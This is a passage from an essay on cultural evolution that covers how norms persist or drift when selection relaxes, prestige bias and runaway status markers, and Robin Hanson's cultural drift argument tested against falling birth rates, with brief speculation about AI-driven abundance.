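The norm needs an advantage of about 5.3% to make up for the learners who drop it. Abundance that removed only half of the original advantage would therefore eliminate the norm, although very slowly.

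A norm that has lost its advantage declines faster the more often learners drop it, just as a trait that has lost its function declines faster the more it reduces an organism's fitness. If only 1% of learners dropped the norm each round, its share of the population would take 69 rounds to halve. If 5% dropped it each round but 1% of those without it rediscovered it on their own, it would settle at about 17% instead of disappearing. Human psychology may well lead people to keep rediscovering a norm of fairness, but probably not a norm of punctuality.

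Prestige could also replace income as the reason people copy the norm. Suppose work no longer makes anyone richer, but the townspeople still admire hard workers and so copy them 10% more often. The selection term returns to its old value and the norm stays at 45%. Someone who only counted the norm's followers would not notice the change. Like the wings of the steamer-duck, the norm has survived because it has a new use.

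Selection still acts on the norm, but it now depends on what people happen to admire and is no longer functional selection. If they came to admire leisure instead and copied hard workers 10% less often than others, selection would reverse, and the norm would lose half its followers in about six rounds rather than 13.5.

### Norms that outlived their function

People often follow useful customs without knowing what they are for. Nunn's *History as evolution* gives the example of cooks in much of Latin America, who traditionally boil dried maize with limestone or ash. This helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease common among people who live mostly on maize. A cook who doesn't know this has no reason to stop when a better diet makes the practice unnecessary. Norms with hidden functions might therefore last longer than norms whose purpose everyone understands.

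Honour culture in the US South is a well-known candidate for a norm that outlived its purpose. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen traced it to settlers from herding regions of Britain. Thieves can easily drive off a herd, so where the law was weak, a man could protect his animals by being known to answer any insult with violence. In an experiment from the 1990s, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues had someone bump into male students at the University of Michigan and insult them. Students from the South reacted with more anger and larger rises in stress hormones than students from the North, though they probably had no livestock to guard. The experiment is evidence that men's responses to insults differ by region, but it is much weaker evidence that herding caused the difference.

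Research on the plough gives stronger evidence of a cause. Ploughing takes more strength than hoeing, and according to an old hypothesis, societies that adopted the plough came to see field work as men's work and the home as women's place. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) compared the descendants of societies that had used the plough with those of societies that had not. The descendants of plough users had less equal attitudes about gender, and fewer of the women had jobs, ran businesses or took part in politics. The pattern held across countries, districts within a country and ethnic groups within a district.

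Societies that already had unequal gender roles might have been more willing to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues compared places by how well their soil and climate suited the crops that benefit most from the plough. Existing gender norms could hardly have influenced soil or climate, and the results were similar. They also found that among children of immigrants who grew up in the same European country or in the United States, those whose ancestors had used the plough still held less equal beliefs about gender. Local laws and farming can't easily explain this difference, so families probably passed the beliefs on. Other things that families pass on, such as religion, could have contributed.

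A difference between groups can last even while the norm is fading. Suppose that 80% of one population and 40% of another hold a norm, and both shares then fall by half, to 40% and 20%. A researcher would still find the norm twice as common in the first population and might report that it had persisted, although each population had lost half its holders. Studies like the one on the plough show that history still affects people's values, but not that those values have stayed the same.

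Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, ask why some groups hold on to tradition more than others. In their model, each person chooses between two actions, one of which suits the current environment. The right action earns β and the wrong one loses β. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation, which costs them nothing. Everyone else pays κ to find out which action is right. In each generation there is a probability Δ of a shock, after which either action is equally likely to be the right one. As long as κ is less than β and Δ is less than κ/β, the share of traditionalists settles at

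x = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

If the right action has a payoff of 10 and finding it reduces that payoff by 4, then 83% of people follow tradition when the chance of a shock is 10%, 36% do when it is 30%, and none do when it is 40% or higher.

The model is another reason to doubt premise 4, that the change would be large and fast. In the model, everyone becomes a traditionalist if being right isn't worth the effort of finding out. So if AI made people's choice of norms almost irrelevant to their welfare, they might keep the norms they had, apart from neutral drift. AI could also have the opposite effect, by making it much easier to find out what works or by making the world less stable.

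To test the model, Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate had varied across seventy 20-year generations, from the year 500 to 1900, in the homelands of different ethnic groups. They estimated past climate from evidence such as tree rings and ice cores. In the World Values Survey, people whose ancestors had lived with more variation considered tradition less important. Among immigrants' children in the same US city, those with such ancestors were also more likely to marry outside their ancestry and less likely to speak their traditional language at home. These children no longer live in their ancestors' climate, so if the result is right, their attachment to tradition, strong or weak, has outlasted the conditions that produced it.

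This result calls for some caution. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the original paper's description of its individual-level analyses with its code and found several major inconsistencies. A published correction addressed only some of them. When Bertoli and colleagues made the code match the description, they found a "more nuanced relationship" between climate and tradition.

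A more general problem with this kind of research is that neighbouring places resemble one another, so a study of hundreds of districts may contain far fewer independent cases than it seems to. *Persistence* (2023), a critical review that repeats and extends the analysis of seven such papers, concludes that together they provide "moderate evidence" that events and values affect people's descendants several generations later. This makes it plausible that some norms outlive their function by centuries, but it doesn't show what proportion do, because researchers tend to study norms that have left a visible trace.

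### Where the analogy with biology fails

Under relaxed selection, a generation of the fruit flies in the drought experiment lasted three weeks, but a round of cultural copying has no fixed length. It could take 25 years if children learn a norm from their parents, or an afternoon if adults pick it up from strangers. The 13.5 rounds in the example could therefore take more than three centuries or less than a month.

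It is also often unclear who learned from whom. Nettle describes two people who work out a theory together by discussing drafts and correcting each other. Both change their minds several times, and neither is simply the other's teacher. People form many moral and political views this way. The number of learners each person influences is then hard to define, and so is selection in the sense of the Price equation.

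A squirrel inherits a fear of snakes even if its ancestors haven't encountered one for thousands of years. Children can't learn a norm that nobody follows, mentions or writes about, so norms for rare emergencies are more fragile than vestigial behaviour in animals, unless stories, ceremonies or schools pass them on. But people can revive a norm from an old book long after everyone has stopped practising it.

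The most important difference is that people can change their norms on purpose. Giuliano and Nunn mention that the village of Peri, on the island of Manus, and the Polynesian community of Tikopia both abandoned their traditional practices for European customs within one generation of contact. They also mention that Puritan colonists on Providence Island, off Nicaragua, gave up their traditional values in the seventeenth century and turned to large-scale slavery and privateering.

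In the Price equation, a learner who rejects a norm after careful thought adds to the transmission term in the same way as one who forgets it or finds it inconvenient. The equation can therefore help measure how much a society's norms have changed, but it can't distinguish value drift from a change people made for good reasons.

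## Prestige bias and the spread of harmful customs

A town can keep a norm of hard work after work stops paying, as long as people still admire and copy hard workers. If AI produced everything, norms might therefore depend much more on whom people admire. Prestige bias, the tendency to copy admired people, usually helps useful habits spread, but it can also spread useless or harmful ones, even in poor societies where mistakes have serious consequences.

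### Why admiration is usually a good guide

A young hunter who wants to learn from the best hunter in camp may struggle to find out who that is, because luck decides so many hunts. Henrich and Gil-White (2001) proposed in *The evolution of prestige* that learners solve this problem by watching each other. Learners flatter skilled people and do them favours in exchange for the chance to observe them closely. A newcomer can see who gets this treatment and copy that person without judging anyone's hunting.

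The theory distinguishes prestige from dominance, in which people give way out of fear. People may let a bully take the best cut of meat, but they don't go to the bully to learn tracking. They defer to prestigious individuals freely, so their deference is some evidence of skill.

A learner who has found the right person to copy still doesn't know which of that person's habits matter. A hunter's success might come from good bows, careful tracking or a full night's sleep. In their review of the evidence, *Prestige-biased social learning*, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) explain that learners may benefit from copying everything, even if they sometimes copy a magic charm or a tattoo as well.

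People may not need a special instinct to imitate those who succeed. In a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Success or Prestige*, Dan Sperber pointed out that ordinary good sense would lead them to do so, at least in the activity those people succeed at. But good sense alone gives them less reason to copy unrelated traits, such as a successful person's tattoo.

The shortcut works only if admired people are more skilled, and the evidence for this is limited. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men ranked by others as the best hunters did better in tests of archery, strength with a bow and knowledge of animal calls, but not in tests of eyesight. Among the Tsimane in Bolivia, good hunters received more respect, but another study found no link between men's prestige and their knowledge of medicinal plants. That study asked villagers to name important men, and 72% of the nominations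 went to people with formal positions, so it may have measured power instead of prestige. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that it is hard to say with confidence whether prestige is correlated with skill.

### The price of trusting custom

In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson argue that people can't have the benefits of culture without some of its errors. Their main example is the kayak. An Arctic hunter needed a boat that was fast, light and safe in freezing seas, and building one involved dozens of choices about the frame, skins and joints. No individual could test all the combinations. A young hunter could try one or two changes, but had to take nearly everything else on trust from older relatives.

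The same trust also leads people to adopt bad ideas. Boyd and Richerson compare it to the dislike of bitter tastes, which is an imperfect guard against poison because some poisons aren't bitter and some bitter plants are good food once cooked. A tongue that could identify every harmful compound would take far too many resources to build, so we evolved a rough guide instead. Similarly, to reject every harmful custom, people would have to work out for themselves what each custom does, and they copy others because they can't do that.

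People are likely to be most credulous about customs they can't test for themselves, such as trial by jury. Boyd and Richerson give family organisation as an example. Someone can't marry in several ways and compare how the children turn out, so most people stay close to local custom.

Prestige bias explains how harmful customs can enter a culture, but not how many there are. Rogers argued in 1988 that early models in which culture departs from what genes favour were inconclusive. One model, for example, did not let genes evolve alongside culture. Such evolution might in time make people less willing to copy harmful customs.

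### How a status marker can run away

In the 1940s the anthropologist William Bascom described how farmers on Pohnpei, an island in Micronesia, competed to bring the largest yam to a feast. Some yams took several men to carry. The winner gained a reputation for ability and hard work, and families sometimes went hungry at home while they had large yams in the ground. Boyd and Richerson later cited this competition as a possible example of a runaway process.

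The idea comes from biology, where it may explain the peacock's tail. Once most peahens prefer long tails, a hen that picks a long-tailed mate will have sons that other hens find attractive. Her chicks inherit genes for long tails from their father and genes for the preference from her. Because the same birds carry both sets of genes, every choice of a long-tailed mate also spreads the preference for long tails. The tail keeps growing until it becomes too dangerous for its owner.

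The same thing could happen with yams, without any genes. At first, a large yam is a sensible sign of a good farmer. People who copy the farmer with the largest yam learn how to grow large yams, and also learn to believe that large yams make a farmer worth copying. The next generation has bigger yams and cares more about size. Eventually farmers grow yams to compete rather than to eat, and the biggest yam no longer shows who feeds a family best.

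The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows why cost matters. Let x be how far a status marker exceeds its useful size. In each round, admiration adds s to the marker, and its cost takes away c times its current size:

change in x = s − cx

The marker stops growing when the two are equal, at x = s/c. The table starts from zero and sets s at 0.1.

| Cost c | Size after 10 rounds | Size after 100 rounds | Where it settles |
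|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 1.0 | 7.9 | 20 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | Never |

A marker's harm has little effect on its growth in the first ten rounds but a large effect later. If a marker had settled at 2 and its harm then fell to a tenth of its earlier level, the marker would start growing again, at first by 0.09 a round.

This version keeps s fixed, so it leaves out the feedback between the marker and the preference. If admiration grows in proportion to the marker, s becomes kx and the change in each round is (k − c)x. The marker then grows without limit if k is larger than c and dies out if k is smaller. With k at 0.04 and c at 0.05, it shrinks by 1% a round. If c fell to 0.005, the same marker would grow by 3.5% a round and double about every 20 rounds. So abundance might enlarge existing status markers and also revive some that had been too burdensome to last.

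But making a marker easier to acquire may also make it less admirable. If a machine could grow a giant yam for anyone who asked, people could learn nothing about a farmer from a yam, and s would fall along with c. The markers most likely to run away would be those that cost little money but still distinguish people from one another, such as fine points of speech, taste or doctrine. Even in a rich society, time and pain would still limit markers that require years of training or damage to the body.

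Nobody seems to have shown a complete runaway in a real custom, in which both the marker and the preference for it grew over time. Richerson, Borgerhoff Mulder and Vila (2001), in *Principles of Human Ecology*, call the process hypothetical, although Richerson helped to develop the theory. Richerson and Boyd (2005), in *Not By Genes Alone*, admit that researchers hardly know how strong each force in cultural evolution is in any actual case.

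Art may be an example. Verpooten and Dewitte showed people portraits of women and told some of them that the pictures came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The museum's name had little influence on people without training in art, who preferred the more attractive faces. Art experts liked the pictures more if they believed the museum owned them, and they preferred the less attractive faces. A runaway among experts could have pulled their taste away from ordinary human preferences in this way. But experts might also have learned to see things in a picture that other people miss, or they might have wanted to show that they weren't beginners.

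Financial markets may contain a similar loop. Using a simple model of prices, Bell (2013) found in *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* that copying famous investors can create or worsen market bubbles.

### When followers attract followers

Prestige can also reinforce itself without any marker. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2024) models a population in which learners choose role models one after another. Each learner considers how successful a role model seems and how many learners have already chosen that person. If α, the weight on apparent success, is 1, learners consider only that, and as α approaches 0, they increasingly choose whoever already has followers.

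Suppose one person in a population of 1,000 discovers a slightly better way of doing something, which gives a role model who uses it a 0.5% advantage in apparent success. By Egozi and Ram's formula, the discovery has about a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone if only success counts. If α is 0.01, the chance is about 0.1%, almost exactly the same as for a discovery with no advantage. Strong prestige bias thus makes it harder for a population to tell good ideas from indifferent ones, much as neutral drift does.

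The number of followers someone has is still useful information if the people who chose first chose well. Egozi and Ram also let each learner pick the best possible α. Late learners did best by relying more on earlier learners' choices, and their errors were much smaller than when everyone used the same fixed α. Relying on earlier choices works because somebody in the chain looked at success. If nobody could judge success, or there was no success to judge, the number of followers would mostly reflect luck.

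### What the experiments found

Experiments on prestige bias give mixed results. In one that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, participants designed virtual arrowheads and could copy designs from four other people. They tended to copy the designs that others had spent the most time looking at. When they could later see everyone's scores too, they relied on viewing time about as much as on scores, even though the two were unrelated.

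That result suggests that people keep following prestige after it stops being useful, but a later experiment suggests otherwise. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) found that people used prestige only when it had some connection with success and they couldn't see scores directly. Prestige arose from the participants' own choices, which makes the experiment more realistic.

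Small children can respond to prestige too. In one study, three- and four-year-olds saw two adults, one whom bystanders watched for ten seconds and one whom they ignored. The children's odds of learning from the first adult were more than twice their odds of learning from the second. In another study, however, children aged two to seven copied pointless actions from an adult others had ignored just as often as from an adult others had watched.

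The spread of harmful customs depends heavily on whether people admired for one skill are also copied in other matters, because a good hunter's views on marriage may be no better than anyone else's. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, tested this with 397 people in an online quiz on geography, art, languages and the weights of objects. Participants could answer each question themselves or use another player's answer. In the second part, those who used another player's answer could choose between two kinds of information about the other players.

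Participants strongly preferred to know how often others had copied a player on the same topic. When that was unavailable, they preferred a player's popularity across all topics to popularity on a single different topic. But when the only alternative was a random identity number, they chose popularity on a different topic about 89% of the time, by the study's estimates.

This made some sense, because people who did well on one topic also tended to do fairly well on others. Players in that condition copied on only 7% of questions, compared with 14% to 20% in the other conditions. People seem to treat general fame as a poor source of advice that is still better than nothing. This is somewhat reassuring about factual questions, but the quiz had right answers, and participants could win $20 for finding enough of them.

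With opinions, an expert's prestige may carry over to unrelated subjects. In the Overcoming Bias post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, Hanson quotes an account of a study in which people gave their views on student activism after hearing an expert's opinion. Some heard from an expert on activism and others from an expert on the Ming dynasty, and both groups were equally likely to adopt the expert's view. An opinion about student protest resembles a norm more than a quiz answer does, since nobody can check it against a score. However, one old study of a single topic is weak evidence.

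Prestige doesn't always affect taste either. Acerbi and Tehrani asked people how much they liked various quotations, some attributed to famous people such as Vincent van Gogh and others to invented people such as "Winston Perkins". The names made no detectable difference, and people liked the quotations that others had liked when they saw them without names. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (2021), Berl and colleagues had people listen to a creation story in a more or less prestigious accent and then recall it. Prestige affected what they remembered, but several kinds of content, including information about social relationships and survival, had a larger effect.

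According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, prestige bias seems to be weak when a task is easy, when it doesn't matter to the person doing it, and when nothing depends on getting it right. They also note that accounts of small societies contain little evidence that people prefer to copy prestigious individuals, though earlier anthropologists may not have been looking for it.

Abundance could strengthen or weaken prestige bias. Without wealth as a guide to whom to copy, people might rely more on prestige. But if their choice of norms no longer affected how well they lived, they would have less reason to look for a good role model and might adopt whatever norms they found appealing. Content bias would then shape norms more than prestige would. None of these experiments lasted long enough, or involved norms important enough, to show which effect would be larger.

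### Harmful customs that need no prestige

Some harmful practices spread for reasons unrelated to admiration. In 2009, Tanaka, Kendal and Laland published a model of medical treatments in which people learn about a remedy by seeing a sick person use it. Patients who take an effective remedy soon recover and stop using it, while those who take a useless one keep using it for as long as the illness lasts, so others have more time to see the useless remedy.

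Suppose a herb cures a fever in 4 days, while a useless charm lets it run its full course of 12. If a patient inspires one new user for every 10 days of treatment, the herb gains 0.4 new users per patient and the charm 1.2. A remedy that slightly prolonged the illness would spread even faster, provided it didn't kill the patient. The charm loses its advantage if patients give up on it after 4 days, so the outcome depends on how quickly people abandon a remedy that isn't working.

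Medical trials have made this less of a problem for fevers. It may still be a problem for troubles that abundance would not remove, such as loneliness, boredom or a lack of purpose. People who found a good remedy for loneliness might stop talking about it, while people with a bad one could go on practising and recommending it for years. Nobody appears to have tested this extension of the model.

Tasmania is the most famous case of a society that may have lost useful knowledge. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a simple set of tools and did not eat scaled fish, yet archaeologists have found fish bones and bone tools from earlier periods. In 2004 Joseph Henrich argued that the population, probably only a few thousand people, had been too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

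In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners end up less skilled than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or insight. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical learner falls short, β is how much learners vary, and N is the number of people learning. A larger population has more chances of producing someone who surpasses the teacher. If α is seven times β, a skill needs about 620 people to survive, and if α is nine times β, it needs about 4,550. Henrich (2009) makes the related argument that large, well-connected populations also invent more.

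Other researchers dispute nearly every part of this account. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that differences in foragers' tools have more to do with their environment and how often they move than with population size. On this view, the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for the island, and they may have given up fishing because seals and shellfish offered more food for the effort. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues challenged the wider claim that population size explains how complex a society's tools become.

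If Henrich's mechanism is real, it would threaten practised skills more than simple rules. Eight billion people can easily remember that lying is wrong. But N is only the number of people learning a skill, which could become small if AI did the job for everyone else. Norms of self-government rely on people who can settle a quarrel between neighbours or chair a difficult meeting, and these skills take practice.

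### Could the harmful customs be useful after all?

Outsiders have often dismissed customs as pointless and later discovered their function. In Fiji, for example, taboos prohibit pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating certain marine species that can carry dangerous toxins. Women learn the taboos mainly from older relatives, though almost a quarter of those surveyed said they had learned them from a *yalewa vuku*, or wise woman. Prestige therefore seems to have helped spread a custom that protects people.

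Pohnpei's yams might have hidden benefits as well. A feast distributes food, and growing a giant yam shows that a man is patient and knows his soil, which may matter to neighbours choosing an ally or a son-in-law. Biologists call this a costly signal. The waste helps make the signal convincing, because a lazy or incompetent farmer couldn't produce such a yam. Under this explanation, making giant yams easy to grow would destroy the signal, whereas in the runaway model it would let the marker become more extreme.

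The objection is a good reason to doubt any list of harmful customs compiled without measuring the harm. But like subjective selection, it can explain any custom unless its supporters name a specific benefit and who receives it. They could then test whether people who follow the custom do better than those who don't. The answer may also depend on whose interests count, since a feast could be good for the chief who hosts it but bad for the hungry family that supplies the yams.

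The results of such tests would affect how much harm we should expect from abundance. If most strange customs turn out to be useful, selection on norms has been very effective, and more could be lost when it ends. If many are truly harmful, scarcity never reliably removed bad norms, and the customs of a rich society might not be much worse than those of a poor one. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because researchers have no representative sample of customs with measured costs and benefits.

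### What people might admire when skill no longer pays

Any account of prestige under AI abundance has to be inferred from smaller changes. In several villages, the sources of prestige have changed with the economy. In Joseph Walker's interview *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, Boyd says that the most prestigious man in a Fijian village used to be the one who grew the best yams, but now it is the teacher, the policeman or someone else with a salary. Boyd and Richerson think such changes also help to explain falling birth rates, because the new positions require long schooling.

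Respect and influence can change at different speeds, as they have among the Tsimane. Villagers still respect good hunters, but hunting ability no longer gives a man more influence when the community meets to settle a dispute, while formal education and fluent Spanish do. If AI made most economic skills unnecessary, people might likewise go on respecting doctors and engineers for a generation while giving their opinions little weight.

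Formal positions could become more important. Even if AI does the work, an official may still decide how to distribute what it makes, and people tend to pay attention to those who control something they want. Deference to such officials would then be partly a response to dominance, which Henrich and Gil-White distinguished from prestige.

Contests between people would probably survive as well. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, and people still admire the human champions. People could also earn admiration through sport, music and scholarship, even if machines did all of them better. The champions' other habits and opinions would then spread with their fame. Some habits, such as patience and regular practice, may be good for almost anyone, but the champions' political opinions may be no better informed than other people's.

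Generosity is a more hopeful possible source of prestige. Experiments and fieldwork link the two, and Jiménez and Mesoudi consider generosity especially hard to fake. A gift of food would mean little if everyone had plenty, but time, patience and care for a difficult relative would still be scarce. A society that admired people for giving these could keep its norms of kindness without economic pressure.

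Confidence is easy to fake, and people may be famous without having achieved anything else. Jiménez and Mesoudi mention the concern that digital media already lead young people in poor countries to follow distant celebrities instead of nearby adults whose skills suit local conditions. Under abundance, following the wrong person would do less harm, but people would also be less likely to discover the mistake.

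Groups also differ in what impresses them. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that a suit suggests competence in many settings but not among punks, who might be more impressed by a multicoloured Mohawk. A group's values determine whom it admires, and prestige bias can then spread and exaggerate those values. Under abundance, a community that already honours generosity could therefore become more generous, while one that honours display might become more extravagant.

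## Falling birth rates and Robin Hanson's cultural drift argument

A community can go on admiring the wrong people for a long time if nothing penalises the mistake. In a poor world, a village that cared more about display than about its harvest might starve or lose its land to a better-run neighbour. Robin Hanson argues that rich societies largely escaped such penalties long before AI, and that many of their norms have been getting worse ever since. His main evidence is the fall in birth rates. If he is right, the past century or two is a partial preview of what abundance does to norms.

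Hanson developed the argument in a 2024 essay, *Beware Cultural Drift*, and in dozens of blog posts. *My Culture Posts* lists the posts up to February 2025. The argument has five steps.

1. Individuals can't easily vary some norms on their own, so these norms improve mainly when better cultures replace worse ones.
2. The number of distinct cultures has collapsed.
3. War, famine and disease now rarely eliminate a culture.
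4. Norms change faster than they used to, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether they are adaptive.
5. These norms are therefore moving away from adaptive ones.

### How the steps fit together

Hanson thinks some parts of culture are still improving. In *Our Big Oops*, he credits the modern world with record innovation in technology and business. A company can try a new tool and keep it if it is profitable. Step 1 is about norms, such as the usual age of marriage or how much of a parent's time a child is supposed to need. A couple can ignore these norms, but they can't change what employers, schools and neighbours expect of them.

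Hanson's main evidence for this step comes from companies. In an interview on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he says that industries improve mostly because good firms replace bad ones, and much less because existing firms get better. Managers can dismiss almost anyone and could make a fortune by repairing a bad company culture, yet they usually fail. Rutt, who has run two such turnarounds, guessed that about a third succeed, and Hanson suspected the true share was lower. Nobody has as much power over a country's culture as managers have over a company's, or as strong a reason to fix it. But the comparison rests largely on the impressions of two people, and a firm may also decline because its market has changed.

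In Hanson's account, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures three hundred years ago. They lived close to subsistence, and neighbours soon replaced any that went badly wrong. Nation states then merged them into a few hundred national cultures, and the elites of those nations now share a single set of norms. Cultures now rarely die, so the main selection left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

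Part of this history is doubtful. If selection between groups was always as slow as the New Guinea estimate suggests, it can't have corrected peasant cultures quickly, and less has been lost than Hanson thinks. Peasants may have adjusted faster by copying successful neighbours, but countries can still do that.

Step 4 has better support, at least regarding speed. The world's population used to double about once in a thousand years, and its economy now doubles in less than twenty, so a norm that suited one generation may not suit the next. People also change norms on purpose, and Hanson observes that many of the modern era's most admired figures were activists who did so.

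*Abstraction Worsens Drift* adds another cause. Specific rules soon go out of date in a fast-changing world, so people come to rely on abstract goals such as fairness. But people have to infer these goals from what others do, and two people may draw different conclusions from the same behaviour. These errors would mostly cancel out if everyone learned from many independent examples, but not if millions of people learn from the same film or famous event.

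The argument holds even if selection continues. Suppose change moves norms v units away from the adaptive ones each generation, and selection closes a fraction s of the gap. The gap settles at v/s. If v doubles and s falls to a fifth of its old value, the gap eventually becomes ten times as wide. Nobody has measured v or s for a real society, so we have to judge whether modern norms are far from adaptive by their results.

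### Three predictions

In *Culture Drift Predicts Decadence*, the changes Hanson expects include some norms drifting at random and others returning to something like foragers' ways, because selection no longer holds people to the habits of farmers. Hanson thinks this return could explain why people now have more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion, self-control and fertility.

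The remaining prediction is decadence, by which Hanson means norms that increasingly tolerate laziness, pleasure and short-sightedness and do less to make people cooperate. Selfish choices are the easiest to find. For example, the head of a company division can quickly see how to get a bigger budget, but may never notice the damage this does to other divisions. Bosses exist partly to prevent this, and Hanson thinks norms do the same job for a whole society. When conditions change quickly, old norms stop fitting before anyone has found good replacements.

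These predictions are hard to prove wrong, because almost any trend fits at least one of them. Hanson, for example, counts longer schooling as a sign of decadence because he considers it a poor investment, even though giving up income now for the sake of the future looks like the opposite of decadence. People who work less as they get richer may also be making a sensible choice.

Birth rates are a better test. Births are easy to count, and a population that stays below replacement level eventually disappears, so lasting low fertility is maladaptive almost by definition. People still dispute whether a change in norms caused low fertility.

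### Cultural explanations for small families

Falling fertility has long puzzled people who study human evolution, because the societies that can best afford children have the fewest. Vining called this the "central theoretical problem of human sociobiology" in 1986 (cited in Colleran, 2024, *A Theory of Culture for Evolutionary Demography*).

*Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes Richerson and Boyd's explanation of falling birth rates, which is based on prestige. Modern economies need managers, politicians and other professionals, and people compete hard for these well-paid positions. Those who put off having children while they study and build a career are more likely to succeed. Others copy them because they are successful, and so pick up beliefs that lead to small families.

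A preference for small families could hardly spread if people learned their norms only from their parents. Suppose half the adults in a town prefer small families and have 1.5 children on average, while the other half have 3. If all the children took after their parents, the share who prefer small families would fall to 33% in the next generation and 20% in the one after. But if children learned from their teachers, and 80% of teachers preferred small families, then 80% of the children would too, however few children the teachers had. Richerson and Boyd therefore attribute the fall in fertility partly to the growing influence of people other than parents.

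Hanson's earlier explanation also relied on prestige. He proposed that wealthy parents who had fewer children could spend more on each, which gave those children higher status, and other people copied the habits of high-status families. He now thinks this explanation fits earlier centuries better and Richerson and Boyd's fits the present better.

Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the people around us influence how many children we have, even if nobody envies their careers. Relatives have an evolutionary interest in one another's children, so they tend to encourage each other to have them. Friends and colleagues have less reason to. As people move away for work and spend less time with their families, they hear less of this encouragement, and each generation grows up thinking that fewer children is normal.

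Both accounts predict that communities with few outside influences will keep having large families. Richerson and Boyd point to the Amish and the Hutterites, two Anabaptist Christian groups in North America. Both groups are fairly wealthy, but their customs limit outside influence, and they have not gone through the usual fall in fertility. So wealth alone does not lower birth rates. It is harder to tell which of their customs makes the difference, because these groups are unusual in many ways. Members who want a different life can also leave, so those who remain look more committed to large families than everyone who grew up in the group.

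### Soap operas and the French example

Brazil's fertility fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, though the government never had a policy of reducing it. Over the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%. Many Brazilians watched the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, on a single network, Rede Globo. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 of these programmes and found that most of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21% had only one.

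Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so La Ferrara and her colleagues could compare fertility before and after it arrived. Women who could receive the signal were 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's summary, *Brazilian soap operas shown to impact social behaviors*. The drop was about 6% of the average, similar to the effect of two more years of education. It was largest among women aged 35 to 44, with no clear effect below 25, which suggests that viewers stopped having children sooner rather than starting later.

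Fertility did not drop in an area until Globo's signal arrived, and the signal's arrival in neighbouring areas had no effect. This suggests that the drop did not occur simply because Globo expanded first into places where fertility was already falling. The content of the programmes seems to have mattered too, since a rival network that mostly showed imported programmes had no significant effect on fertility. Where Globo was available, there was a 33% chance that an area's 20 most popular names for children included a character's name from that year's *novelas*, compared with 8.5% elsewhere.

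This is good evidence that admired strangers can change how many children people have, but the effect was small compared with the total decline. A 6% cut from the 1970 level is about 0.35 children per woman, or roughly an eighth of the fall by 1991.

French families became small before 1830, even though England was far more industrial at the time. In *Fertility and Modernity*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021) studied how the shift to smaller families spread across Europe between 1830 and 1970, and found that it came earlier to regions whose languages were closer to French. This held after they controlled for distance from coalfields, which predicts early industry, and for how close each region's language was to English.

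Ron Lesthaeghe had earlier matched 70 French-speaking villages with economically similar Dutch-speaking neighbours across Belgium's language border. Fertility fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the 70 pairs, by an average of 20 years. Spolaore and Wacziarg found the same pattern in their own data when they compared cities with similar literacy rates.

| City | Regional language | Literacy in 1880 | Start of the fall in fertility | Marital fertility index, 1881–1910 |
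|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liège | French | 59% | 1875 | 0.50 |
| Bruges | Dutch | 61% | 1905 | 0.80 |
| Barcelona | Catalan, which is close to French | 43% | 1865 | 0.46 |
| Bilbao | Basque, which is unrelated to French | 46% | 1925 | 0.71 |

An index of 1 would mean that married women had as many children as Hutterite women did in the 1920s, which is close to the highest rate ever recorded.

Colleran warns that calling a pattern "cultural" may only name the group that shows it, without explaining it. Spolaore and Wacziarg do suggest a mechanism, that people learn more easily from others whose language and habits resemble their own. Every region they studied eventually adopted small families, even those least like France, so the language barrier delayed the new norm but didn't stop it. Their data are less informative about why the French changed first. They mention the weakening of the Church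 and the spread of secular values, but historians still disagree about the cause.

### What economists add

Economists usually explain small families by what children cost and what parents gain from them. In 1960 Gary Becker argued that industrial growth raises the value of parents' time, so each hour spent on a child means giving up more income. Others point out that when fewer children die, parents need fewer births to reach the family size they want. Schooling also leads parents to spend more on each child and have fewer children.

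European history doesn't fit the simplest version of this argument well. Spolaore and Wacziarg found that income per person did not significantly predict the level of fertility or the date of its fall across 37 European populations. But fertility was lower where more people were educated, fewer infants died and more people lived in towns. They also cite De La Croix and Perrin, whose purely economic model explains 38% of the variation in fertility over time and between regions in nineteenth-century France.

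Spolaore and Wacziarg combine the economic and cultural explanations. In their model, parents have fewer children only if economic conditions give them a reason to and the norms around them allow it. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. It also makes fertility a weaker test of Hanson's argument, because part of the decline is a response to incentives that would have affected people under almost any norms.

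Another difficulty is that falling birth rates may not fit Hanson's own definition of drift. In the interview with Rutt, Hanson counts a cultural change as drift only if it results neither from selection nor from an evolved way of responding to circumstances. Many of the anthropologists Colleran describes assume that people do have such evolved responses when it comes to reproduction. If humans evolved to seek status for themselves and their children, and modern conditions make status very expensive, small families could be an old response that is now maladaptive, which Hanson's definition would not count as drift.

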